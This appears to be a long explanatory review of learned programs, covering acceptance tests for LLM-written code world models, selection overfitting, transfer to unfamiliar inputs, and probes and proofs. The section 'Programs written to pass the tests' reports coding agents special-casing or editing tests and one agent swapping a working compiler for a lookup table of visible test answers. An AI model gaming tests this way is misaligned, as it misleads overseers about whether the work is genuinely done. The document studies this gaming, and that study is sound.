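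A planner chooses moves by looking ahead, and it can use a code world model, a program that predicts how the environment changes after each action. A planner that plays well reaches positions that random play rarely reaches. Aguilar Martín asked whether a program that passes a test on random games is good enough for a planner.

The main experiment uses a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added one rule. If the game reaches 100 moves with both generals still on the board, the player with more pieces wins, where previously the game was a draw. In 3,000 games of random moves this rule decided 76, or 2.5%. Competent players get that far much more often, in 28% to 43% of games by the paper's own measurements. (The paper also states that the rule decides about half of competent games, which is hard to reconcile with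 those figures.)

Aguilar Martín gave a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, a sample of about 40 random games and the written rules with the new rule left out, and the model wrote a program. An acceptance test compared the program's prediction for every move in the sample with the true game. The model was shown any mismatches so it could correct them, and the program passed once all its predictions matched. Aguilar Martín ran this procedure twenty times. In ten runs, the new rule decided at least one sample game, and all ten programs correctly failed. In the other ten, the new rule decided none of the sample games, and nine programs passed.

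A planner then used each of these nine programs to play against the same planner using the true rules. Both sides simulated 600 continuations before each move. Counting a draw as half a win, the planner scored 0.345 across the nine programs, compared with 0.499 when both sides used the true rules.

Programs written by a language model may contain other faults too, so Aguilar Martín measured the effect of the missing rule alone by writing a version by hand that was exact in every other respect. A planner using this version scored 0.404 in 2,400 games, compared with 0.495 in 2,400 games between two planners with the true rules. The difference is 0.091, with a 95% interval from 0.065 to 0.117. This is the paper's headline result, but no language model wrote the program behind it. A program without the rule is right about more than 98% of the positions that the planner visits, but it loses because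 the remaining few decide games.

By the 3/N rule, this outcome is no surprise. Forty clean games only rule out faults that affect more than about 7.5% of random games, and this one affects 2.5%. Aguilar Martín combines the chance of a miss with the damage that follows:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

Here the play cost is the drop in score when the rule is missing, the rarity is the share of random games in which the rule comes up, and N is the number of games in the test. For the missing rule, 40 games give an expected loss of 0.091 × 0.36, or about 0.033 per game, and 200 games give 0.0005. A somewhat larger random test would have been enough in this case, and random games take little compute.

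How much a program's errors lower the planner's win rate has to be measured, but the drop cannot exceed the probability that the planner calls the program on a position where it is wrong at least once during a game. Given the same random numbers, a game played with the faulty program is identical to one played with the correct program until the first such call. After that, the error can change the result by at most one win.

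Few rules may be both rare in random play and important in competent play. Aguilar Martín first tried five extra rules in Connect Four and one in the chess-like game. The rules that strongly affected competent play each decided at least 12% of random games, so 40 random games would almost certainly reveal them. The rules that random play hardly ever triggered had little or no effect on competent play.

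### Why more examples did not help

A model may fail to add a missing rule to its program even after seeing cases where the rule applies. In one attempt, the model received 54 real examples of the rule being applied and had twelve rounds of correction, but the program still lacked the rule and matched only 95.9% of the tested moves. When the written instructions included the rule, the model coded it correctly the first time.

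A larger experiment used two sizes of GPT-5.4 and samples of 40, 120 or 200 games, with fresh games in each round of correction. All 120 programs lacked the rule, although a sample of 200 games has a better than 99% chance of containing an example. Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages had never included the expected results, so they gave the model little indication of what was wrong. Aguilar Martín corrected the messages and repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, but all 12 programs still lacked the rule. Nine of them got about 99.9% of moves right and failed on exactly the cases the rule covers.

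This seems to conflict with LLM-PV, where a language model worked out ten hidden positions from 100 labelled strings. One likely reason is that LLM-PV's prompt contained no written rules, while the model here had a rulebook that looked complete. In a spot check, Claude Sonnet identified the positions that did not fit but concluded that its treatment of them "already matched the specification". LLM-PV's best results also came from a model that could run its own code on the examples. Aguilar Martín accepts that coding agents or stronger models may be able to infer the rule, and the models in these experiments date from early 2026.

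### Testing where the program will be used

Aguilar Martín designed the game Beacon to make random testing nearly useless. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and must make eight moves. Each move offers two actions, and the player's own type determines which is safe and which loses immediately. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, and a player wins by being the only one to guess correctly. Guessing is easy because a single safe move reveals the opponent's type. Competent players always reach the guessing round, but two random players reach it on average once in 2^16, or 65,536, games.

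A program for Beacon needs a function that works out the hidden types from what a player has observed. Aguilar Martín wrote one by hand that is correct until the guessing round, where it swaps the opponent's type. It made no mistakes in 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games. A program using it lost all 1,200 games against a correct program, whereas two correct programs always draw. The table gives the chance that a random test of a given size misses each of the three faults.

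| Fault | Share of random inputs or games affected | 40 tests | 200 tests | 2,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in the parity function | 1 in 256 | 86% | 46% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| Missing rule in the chess-like game | 1 in 39 | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Swapped type in Beacon | 1 in 65,536 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% | 86% |

Either of two changes to the test catches the fault in Beacon. The first replaces one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent planners, run on the true rules, and it produced four mismatches. The second is a bounded adversarial search, which explores the true game for a counterexample, following the longest lines of play first. It found the fault after 17 positions. Beacon is unusually easy to search because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one line to follow. In most games the number of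 lines grows exponentially, and a search that stops early without finding a fault doesn't rule out faults in the positions it didn't reach.

Both changes get a bad program rejected, but neither repairs it. The single competent game is the more practical of the two. Tests drawn from competent play also limit how high the fault rate in such play is likely to be. If half of N test games come from a competent planner and none shows a fault, the 3/N rule puts the upper limit on the fault rate in that planner's games at about 6/N.

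Access to the code would also have helped in Beacon. The swap is in a conditional branch, so a coverage tool would have shown that the branch was never executed. This would not have worked in the chess-like game, because the code had no such branch.

Aguilar Martín's work is better evidence that the effect can happen than of how often it does. It has a single author and uses small games. The added rule and Beacon were both designed to produce the effect, and Beacon's faulty function was written by hand. The first attempts to teach the rule by example used one run per condition and at most 40 games each. These limitations don't affect the arithmetic of missed cases.

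### Choosing repeatedly on the same examples

The 3/N rule assumes that nobody used the tests to find or choose the program. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the sample games served both as examples for the model and as the acceptance test. When tests are used this way, a guarantee has to cover every program that the search might have returned, as the bound for short programs does. For programs of up to 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, Aguilar Martín's version of that bound guarantees nothing until the program has passed about 7,000 games without a fault.

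Choosing the best of many candidates inflates the winner's validation score, even when the proposer never sees the validation examples. If every candidate guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no examples, the best of five will score about 56% on average, and the best of a thousand about 66%. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) points out that the guarantee for the chosen program does not depend on the length of the programs, provided that the validation cases played no part in the search. The number of candidates affects the guarantee only through the square root of a logarithm, as in the bound for LLM-PV. Choosing among five candidates therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, and 100 examples can be enough to choose from even a long list if the search gets no feedback from them.

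The inflation can be large when there are very few validation examples. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it with GEPA, a method that repeatedly revises the prompts of a language-model program. These programs still call a language model, so they are not strictly learned programs, but the selection works the same way. When GEPA started from a program it had already improved and used 16 validation examples, it reported gains of 25 percentage points on each of two text-classification tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 validation examples, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

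A search that receives its validation score after every attempt can also overfit the validation data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a method of estimating an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and received only the validation error of each method it tried. Over 34 methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never received, the error went from 3.90 to 4.00. One number per attempt was enough feedback for the search to overfit the six models, though such a small sample makes this an extreme case.

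*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) cites statistics research from 2015 showing that repeated optimization against a held-out set destroys the set's statistical guarantees. The paper describes LLM-driven program search as another instance of this problem.

This kind of overfitting does not always happen. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) found only small gaps between validation scores and scores on untouched data when language-model agents developed machine-learning methods for eight datasets. Its explanation resembles the argument for short programs. Most of the agents' methods were simple enough to describe to another agent in a few words, which leaves little room for details of the validation examples. When prompts pushed the agents to exploit the validation data, they did overfit, but the advantage this gave them disappeared when another agent rebuilt the method from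 a short description.

### Programs written to pass the tests

A coding agent that can see the tests can pass them more directly, by writing code that recognizes a test input and returns the expected answer. Programmers call this special-casing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents do this and similar things, using tests altered to contradict the written task. For example, an altered test for a function that detects primes requires it to return False for 7, and an agent can pass by adding a line that does so. The instructions gave the written task priority over the tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

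GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks based on bug fixes in real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short programming puzzles. On the bug fixes, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tests, while Anthropic's mostly edited the tests. The behaviour of these 2025 models depended heavily on the instructions. On a set of puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests.

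For a learned program, the altered test corresponds to a mislabelled example. Labels usually contain some errors, and a proposer that adds a special case for each error produces a worse program with a perfect training score. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only did not stop special-casing. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. LLM-PV is in effect between the two, since its proposer sees one half of the examples and never the other.

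*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked the same features in combination. In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the search procedure had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The procedure kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

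A neural network can memorize its examples just as thoroughly, as the one trained on 100,000 parity strings did. A few held-out examples are enough to reveal the problem in both cases. The memorization is also visible in the compiler's source code, which contains the table, but not in a list of the network's weights.

Deliberate tricks like the lookup table were rare in SpecBench. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that its code for joining tables had added. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be larger for larger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Adding tests for combinations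 of features reduced the gap for a database from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without any attempt to cheat. Zhao and colleagues' term for the whole gap, "reward hacking", is therefore too broad. In one of SpecBench's own cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the failures were invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one with a `break` statement outside a loop. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so nobody had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

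Special cases are easier to find in code than gaps of that sort, because they are visible in the source. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists branches on sample inputs, file paths and expected strings as typical signs, and gives an example from a date-handling library, where an agent had built a condition around the configuration of a visible test. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, changes the suspicious input slightly and runs the program again. For the parity function's condition on the first eight bits, that would mean flipping one of those bits that should not matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

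## Do learned programs hold up better than networks outside the training distribution?

Several research groups have reported that learned programs cope better than networks with inputs unlike the training data, such as strings ten times as long or a race track with sharper bends. One reason to expect this is the loop. The following function returns the parity of all the bits in a string:

```
def label(bits): return sum(bits) % 2
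```

The `sum` function adds up a list of any length. The small parity network with ten inputs has no weights for an eleventh bit, and even a network that accepts longer strings may not carry out the same computation on them.

A program also cannot depend on variables it never reads. The rule for three hidden positions reads only the second, fifth and ninth bits, so adding ninety bits to the end of the string does not affect its result. A trained network, however, usually has small weights on irrelevant inputs. Suppose each irrelevant 1 adds 0.05 to an output that should be 0 or 1, and the network answers 1 whenever the output is above 0.5. Seven irrelevant bits add at most 0.35, which is too little to change an answer. The ninety extra bits bring the number of irrelevant bits to 97. If about half of them are 1, they add about 2.4, and the network answers 1 for practically every string.

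Some programs lack these advantages. A program that adds up "the first ten bits" is as tied to length 10 as the small network, and the training examples cannot rule it out. Similarly, "the parity of the first half" and "the parity of the first five bits" give the same answer on every ten-bit string but different answers on some 20-bit strings, so no number of ten-bit examples can show which rule is right. Any preference between them has to come from something other than the examples, such as the programming language, the proposer's background knowledge or the design of the network.

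### From length 10 to length 100

Singhal and colleagues gave LLM-PV, their propose-and-verify procedure, 200 labelled strings of length 10 and scored the program it selected on strings of up to 100 bits, with no further learning. Networks trained on 200 strings of length 10 often did well on new strings of that length, but their accuracy fell quickly towards 50% as the strings grew. The selected programs often did not depend on length, and they stayed at 100% accuracy on the parity of three hidden positions and on finding a fixed pattern.

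The pattern task shows how much the language model's background knowledge contributed. An eight-bit pattern fits into a ten-bit string in only three places, so few strings contain it. For example, only 11 ten-bit strings contain 10101010. Half of the examples are positive, so the same few positive strings recur throughout the training data. They don't indicate that the pattern could also start at position 60. The language model presumably chose the rule "contains this substring", as most programmers would. A network lacks that background knowledge, so it has no similar bias toward this rule over a list of 11 strings.

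It is also unclear how much of the networks' collapse is a failure of transfer. Networks that Singhal and colleagues trained directly on strings of length 100 also scored little better than chance on these tasks, so 200 examples were too few at that length even without any transfer. A better test would give the networks enough data to succeed at several lengths, then test them on longer strings.

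### The older claim: racing, grids and parking

The claim that programs transfer better became prominent in reinforcement learning, before language models became the main way to search for programs. One of the main benchmarks was TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which an agent receives 29 sensor readings and controls the steering and accelerator. Verma and colleagues (2018) trained networks to drive, then searched for short programs, built from PID controllers, that imitated them. The networks were faster on the tracks they had trained on, but they crashed on all four new tracks, while the programs finished all four.

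A year later, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* found more mixed results. It trained programs and networks on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, which makes 20 pairings. The programs finished at least half of their runs on 10 pairings, and the networks did so on only 2. On those 2, the networks were faster, with lap times of 92 seconds against the programs' 102, and 91 against 201. The paper concluded that the programs' transfer left much room for improvement.

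Karel is a simple robot that moves around a grid, picking up and putting down markers. Trivedi and colleagues (2021) searched for Karel programs on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells and ran them on grids of 100×100. The programs for two of the five tasks transferred perfectly, while a network that received the whole grid as input scored almost zero on every large grid. Inala and colleagues (2020) made a similar claim for a car leaving a parking space. They trained state machines, which switch between a few fixed manoeuvres when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, and tested them in tighter spaces than those used in training.

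Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited these benchmarks in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They suspected that the networks' failures had little to do with representing policies as neural networks.

### Slower cars

On the race tracks, they suspected speed. A car that has learned to drive as fast as possible on an easy track will leave the road when it meets a sharper bend, and the networks were better than the programs at learning to drive fast. The agent's reward at each moment was

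β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. For a car moving forward this equals V × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|), so extra speed pays only while the bracket is positive. With the original β = 1, speed pays for a car on the centre line up to an angle of 45 degrees. With β = 0.5 it pays only up to 27 degrees, and the permitted distance from the centre is also halved. An agent with the lower β therefore has more reason to slow down in bends.

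Rajabpour and colleagues trained networks with β = 0.5 and compared their lap times, in minutes and seconds, with the figures from 2018.

| Track | Program (2018) | Network, β = 1 (2018) | Network, β = 0.5 | Networks that finished, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
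| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | all 4 |

Of the networks that learned the first track, 76% also finished G-Track-2 and 69% finished E-Road. Every network that learned Aalborg also finished both tracks it had not trained on. The Aalborg networks were faster than the program on all three tracks, so they did not finish just by driving slowly.

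These percentages exclude the networks that never learned their training track, which were more than half. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring transfer, since a developer would notice the failure and discard the network, but so many failures mean that training was unreliable. In the 2019 experiments, too, the networks crashed on their own training track in 24% to 92% of runs, depending on the track, compared with 4% to 16% for the programs.

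But the 2019 programs had a head start because their search began from a simple hand-written controller. When the search began from a trained network, the resulting programs also failed on several tracks. The hand-written controller was very slow, taking 244 to 403 seconds a lap, but it never crashed on any of the five tracks. The search produced much faster programs from it, but these crashed on half of the new pairings. Decision trees learned in the same paper drove faster than the programs on every training track but transferred less well.

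Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would stop transferring if the search could optimize them better for their training tracks. This evidence fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the trees differ from the programs in more than speed. A direct test would train programs of one form to drive at several speeds and compare their crashes on new tracks.

### Fewer inputs

For Karel, the difference came from the inputs. Programs in the 2021 language can check whether the way is clear in front, to the left and to the right, and whether there is a marker on the current cell. They can't check the size of the grid. The network that transferred badly received the entire grid. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a small network on just those four yes-or-no checks plus the robot's last action. The last action matters because a robot going up a staircase can have the same surroundings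 as one going down. Each entry in the table gives the score on the small training grids, then the score on 100×100 grids. A perfect score is 1.00.

| Task | Program (2021) | Network with the whole grid (2021) | Network with four checks and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
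| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The small network scored 1.00 on the large grids in four of the five tasks, and the program did so in two. This is not surprising, because the network can encounter only 80 situations, given 16 combinations of four yes-or-no checks and five possible last actions. It amounts to a table with 80 rows, and a larger grid adds none. A policy such as "follow the wall on the right" fits in such a table and works in a maze of any size.

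The 2021 experiments also included a network with the limited inputs and a built-in memory. It scored at most 0.37 on the large grids and often failed on the small ones too. So removing the irrelevant inputs wasn't enough, and the network also had to be simple enough to train. The new comparison also favors the networks, because Rajabpour and colleagues searched for good training settings and ran 30 networks, but took the programs' scores from the 2021 paper. A better search might have found better programs.

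Restricting the inputs can hurt performance. In Harvester, the robot has to collect markers from all over the grid, and the network that saw the whole grid did best on the small version, scoring 0.90. No method worked on the large version, where the test allowed the new network 10,000 steps on a grid of about 10,000 cells. If every cell holds a marker, as in the small version, even a perfect robot would run out of steps about halfway, because it needs one step to reach each marker and another to pick it up.

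### Parking remains hard for both

None of the networks learned in the parking experiments transferred to the test conditions. The two parked cars were between 12.0 and 13.5 units apart in training and between 11.0 and 12.0 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues learned 30 state-machine programs and 15 networks and tried each from 100 starting positions. The networks succeeded in 86% of the training attempts and 18% of the test attempts. The programs succeeded in 26% of the training attempts and 16% of the test attempts.

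Whether programs or networks transfer better depends on the measure. The programs' performance fell less between training and test, but it was lower to begin with, and the networks still solved slightly more of the test cases. Two of the 30 programs solved every training case and every test case. Six of the networks solved every training case, but none solved every test case. A user who wants one dependable controller and can make many attempts would therefore choose a program, though two successes against none is weak evidence. If networks succeeded at the same rate as the programs, one in 15, a batch of 15 networks would still include no successes about 36% of the time.

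### A maze where the program had a map

Rajabpour and colleagues closed much of the gap on the old benchmarks, then proposed a new benchmark, SparseMaze, on which programs should win. Its corridors are two cells wide, so a robot can no longer rely on following a wall and has to remember where it has been. Algorithms for this task use a stack or a queue, data structures that networks have trouble learning from examples.

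The program came from FunSearch, which repeatedly prompts a language model for new versions of a function and builds on those that score best. After 21 rounds, it had found breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that visits all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on. The program scored 1.00 on both 20×20 and 100×100 mazes. Networks with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11.

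The program's large lead over the networks is little evidence about transfer, because the networks had not learned the task at the training size and so had nothing to carry over to the larger mazes. The program's result also comes from a single FunSearch run, compared with 30 training runs for the networks.

The program and the networks also had different inputs. The task, as Rajabpour and colleagues describe it, was for an agent that senses only nearby cells, but the program read the complete map of walls and the position of the goal, which the prompt had explained how to access. It planned the whole route on the map with breadth-first search and then returned the list of moves. A robot that senses only its surroundings cannot carry out this search as it walks, because two cells that the search visits one after the other can lie far apart. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm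 assumes the agent can "jump around". A language model that has a map and knows the standard algorithms faces a much easier problem than a network that must discover from rewards how to explore. A fair rerun would give the networks the map or withhold it from the program.

### The same data for both

Prior knowledge is harder to equalize than inputs or rewards, because the language model that writes the program already has it. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* measured part of its effect. One of the paper's simulated environments is a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs, where one rule increases the number of bugs by a quarter of the debt, rounded down. A small language model translated the written rules into a program that predicts the next state. The program was exact on ten test cases with numbers ten times as large as usual, and still exact at a hundred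 times. A network trained on 10,000 observed steps was exact on 50% of the cases of ordinary size and on none of the larger ones.

The language model had been given the rules, so strictly speaking that program was not learned. The verification step checked only that the code ran and satisfied a set of declared conditions, not that the rules were right. A follow-up experiment removed the written rules. The language model had to work out a program from 1,000 observed steps, and a network was trained on the same steps. The program was exact on 43% of the ordinary cases and 43% of cases ten times as large, while the network fell from 40% to 0%.

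This is the best evidence here that the form of the model matters, because the two started out about equally good and only the program kept its accuracy. But a program that is right 43% of the time is still a poor simulator. Its incorrect rules were as wrong on large numbers as on small ones. Two other language models, one with 30 billion weights, did no better, scoring 33% and 43%. The paper attributes this to the data, since random actions rarely build up enough debt to show how bugs depend on it. In a further experiment, an algorithm chose each action to rule out as many of 108 candidate rules as possible. It found the true rule every time, whereas random actions never identified it in two of the five cases.

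The scoring also suits programs, because a prediction counts only if every number in it is exactly right. One rule takes a quarter of the debt and rounds down, so its output rises by one at every fourth unit. A network whose units output a sum or zero, like the small parity network, can only continue in a straight line beyond the last bend it learned. Even if it learned the slope of one quarter perfectly, it would give 10.25 for a debt of 41, when the right answer is 10. An average error would show whether the network was slightly or far off. The language model could still draw on what it knows about debt, bugs and how people usually write such rules. Replacing the names with arbitrary labels, as Kumar and colleagues did for their tables, would remove some of that advantage.

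### A network that learns its own instructions

If code transfers because of its loops and reusable steps, a network with the same structure should transfer too. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues built such a network in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026). One part takes a few examples of inputs and outputs and writes a short sequence of instructions from a vocabulary it has learned. The other part carries out the instructions one at a time, using the same weights at every step. Gradients normally can't improve an all-or-nothing choice of one instruction from a list, so during training the model uses a blend of instructions that gradually sharpens towards a single choice.

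One of the tasks is to shift a sequence of 20 symbols to the left. The shifts were one to five places in training and six to ten in the test. The model learned one instruction that shifts by one place and another that shifts by two. To shift by eight places, it used the first instruction four times and the second twice. In another task, the model trained on shifts of seven to nine places and was tested on shifts of one to three. In the last task, it trained on single operations and had to combine them in the test.

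The model was right on 99%, 100% and 91% of the cases outside its training distribution, while the networks it was compared with scored at most 3%, 0% and 29%. Those networks included a language-model-style network that took the new task's examples as a prompt and one that continued training on them.

The high scores depend on a search at test time. The model's first sequence of instructions was right in 0%, 0% and 17% of cases. Gradient descent then adjusted the instructions, but not the weights, until they fit the examples of the new task. This test is easier in one respect than LLM-PV's length test, because the model received a few solved examples of each new shift, whereas LLM-PV's program was fixed before any long strings arrived.

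Macfarlane and colleagues also removed parts of the model to find out which ones mattered. The full model averaged 97% on the three tasks, but accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% when they removed either step-by-step execution or discrete instructions. This suggests that the benefit comes from discrete steps that the model can repeat and recombine, and that source code is only one way to get them. A person has to work out what an instruction such as number 231 does by watching its effect, whereas Python code can be read directly.

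The three tasks are small, and each is a sequence of operations, the kind of program the model can represent. Its programs have no if-statements, and their instructions cannot take numbers as arguments. On DeepCoder, a broader benchmark of list-processing programs, the model did better than its closest neural rival on longer programs and new combinations of concepts. The rival, which encodes a whole program as one list of continuous numbers, did better when the order of concepts changed or a new operation appeared.

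### Designing a fair stress test

The comparison needs a task whose correct answer outside the training range follows from what both learners know. If the examples are ten bits long and the task could equally be "the first half" or "the first five bits", a test on longer strings mostly measures whether the learner picked the same rule as the tester. Working out the best score any method could reach before running the test also helps, and would have exposed the step limit in Harvester.

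Both learners then have to solve the task within the training range. Otherwise a low score on the new inputs may only mean that the learner never learned the task, as with the networks in SparseMaze. The program and the network should receive the same inputs, and if they learn from a reward, the tester should try several versions of the reward on both. If the program's search starts from a hand-written controller, the network can start by imitating that controller. The tester should give written rules to both learners or to neither. A network can't read rules, but the tester can use them to generate as many training examples as the network needs.

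Ordinary runs are a poor source of test cases. In the software-team environment, a method that looked up the most similar of 10,000 stored steps reproduced all eight test runs perfectly, but those runs came from the same kind of play as the stored steps. On cases chosen to trigger every branch of the rules, the method was right only 30% of the time. Stress tests need such cases at every distance from the training range, because a test at ten times the usual size can't show whether the model failed gradually or as soon as it left that range.

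Thirty networks are also hard to compare with a single program search, because nobody knows how often the search would succeed if it were repeated. Reporting the share of runs that learn the task, and separately the share of those that transfer, avoids having to choose between 76% of the 13 networks that learned the task and 33% of all 30. If a developer uses the stress test to choose between candidates, the chosen one needs a new stress test.

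### When code fails all at once

A rule that ignores most variables is unaffected by irrelevant ones, but it also misses any that become important later. The 2019 racing paper prints one of its learned programs for the accelerator. If the car is within 0.011 of the centre line, the target engine speed is 0.45 on the sensor's scale, and otherwise it is 0.39. The program reads two of the 29 sensors, and neither detects bends ahead. Both targets are constants that the search tuned on one track.

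The paper's lap times suggest that such constants still affect how a program drives on other tracks. Programs trained on Alpine-2, the slowest track, finished three of the other four tracks, but they took 222 seconds on G-Track, compared with 94 for programs trained there. Programs trained on G-Track crashed in most runs on all three harder tracks.

A constant can also cause a much sharper break. Suppose a search on ten-bit strings returns this version of the parity rule:

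```
def label(bits): return sum(bits[i] for i in range(10)) % 2
```

A learned parity program that loops over `range(10)` is correct on every string of length 10. At length 11 it ignores the last bit, which is 1 in half of all strings, and gives the wrong answer whenever it is, so accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The program gives no error message, and accuracy stays at 50% on longer strings. Testing at length 11 exposes the fault within a few strings. Reading the source also reveals it, and a programmer would fix it by replacing `range(10)` with `range(len(bits))`.

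## What can counterfactual probes and proofs reveal?

A counterfactual probe changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and records how the output changes. A tester can change an input, a value that the model computes along the way, or the model itself, for instance by removing a line of code. The parity rule for three hidden positions shows how each probe works. Here it is with one step per line:

```
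def label(bits):
    total = 0
    total += bits[1]
    total += bits[4]
    total += bits[8]
    return total % 2
```

For the string 0110100010, the total is 3 and the label is 1. Flipping the fifth bit lowers the total to 2, and the label becomes 0. Flipping the third bit changes neither. Under parity, the starting string doesn't affect which flips change the label, because flipping any relevant bit changes the total by one and flipping an irrelevant bit leaves it the same. With most rules, the starting string does matter. Suppose the rule were "1 if the second or the fifth bit is 1". On a string where both are 1, flipping either one alone doesn't change the label, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that neither bit matters.

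Changing an input requires no access to the code, so this test works just as well on a neural network. If the tester already knows that a model computes the parity of certain bits in a ten-bit string, ten runs are enough to identify those bits. Each run uses a string with a single 1, and the model outputs 1 exactly when that bit counts toward the parity. But the tester has to be right about the form of the rule. A function that computes the correct parity except when the first eight bits are all 1 would give the same ten outputs.

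To change an intermediate value, the tester stops the program before its last line and overwrites the total. Replacing 3 with 4 gives the label 0, and replacing it with 5 gives 1, so the last line uses only whether the total is odd. No string produces a total of 4 or 5, because the program adds only three bits, so the probe shows how the last line behaves even on totals the program never reaches. Researchers run similar probes on the units inside neural networks, where it is harder to know which values can occur.

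Removing the line that adds `bits[4]` leaves the parity of two positions, and the answer changes on exactly those strings whose fifth bit is 1. Other removals are easy to misread. In the faulty parity function, the line with the exception affects only 4 of the 1,024 strings, so a tester who compared the function with and without it on random strings could easily see no difference. And if the program set `total = 0` twice, removing either line would change nothing, but removing both would make it crash.

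### From trying every input to proving

Trying every string works at length 10 but not at length 100. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of length 100, and testing them all at a billion runs per second would take 40 trillion years, so the answer has to come from analyzing the code.

That is easy for this function, which reads only three of the 100 positions, so the other 97 can't affect its output. The three positions can hold eight combinations of bits, each shared by 2^97 strings, and checking those eight establishes what the function does on every string. A program that returns `sum(bits) % 2` reads every bit, so the proof needs some simple algebra instead. Flipping one bit changes the sum by exactly one, so it always changes the parity. This holds at every length, provided the inputs are 0s and 1s.

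Symbolic execution automates this kind of reasoning by running a program on unknowns instead of actual values. For the faulty parity function at length 100, the input is unknown bits b1 to b100. The if-statement checks whether the first eight bits are all 1. Since they could be or not, the tool follows both branches and records the condition for each. The output is 1 − p if b1 to b8 are all 1 and p otherwise, where p is the parity of b2, b5 and b9.

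Suppose the tester wants to know whether flipping the first bit can ever change the label. The tool turns this into a list of constraints: two strings agree everywhere except in the first bit, each produces its output by the formulas above, and the outputs differ. A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy them all. It sets some of the unknowns, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A good solver also records what caused the contradiction, so that it can skip every other combination with the same conflict. Here it finds a solution in which b2 to b8 are all 1, and the tester can run the function on both strings to confirm the fault.

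The correct function has only one path, and both strings give the output p. The constraints then require p to differ from itself, which is impossible. When the solver reports that no solution exists, it has proved that flipping the first bit doesn't change the label of any of the 2^100 strings.

A program can have too many paths to check one by one. Thirty if-statements in a row allow up to about a billion paths, and a loop that runs until some condition holds may allow infinitely many. One way to handle a loop is to check only a limited number of rounds, which leaves longer runs unchecked. The other is to find an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. For a loop that computes parity, the invariant can be that the running answer equals the parity of the bits read so far.

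### Proofs about learned policies

Researchers applied solvers to learned policies before language models became the usual way to search for programs. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained networks to play games and then fitted decision trees to the networks' choices. Their method, VIPER, repeatedly plays the game with the current tree, records the network's choice in each position the tree reached, and fits a new tree to all the examples so far. It gives more weight to positions where a wrong move would do more harm.

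One of the games was a simplified Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of a box has to keep a bouncing ball from falling out. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests, but such tests can miss rare failures. The network's own perfect record came from 50 games, which only rules out failure rates above about 6%.

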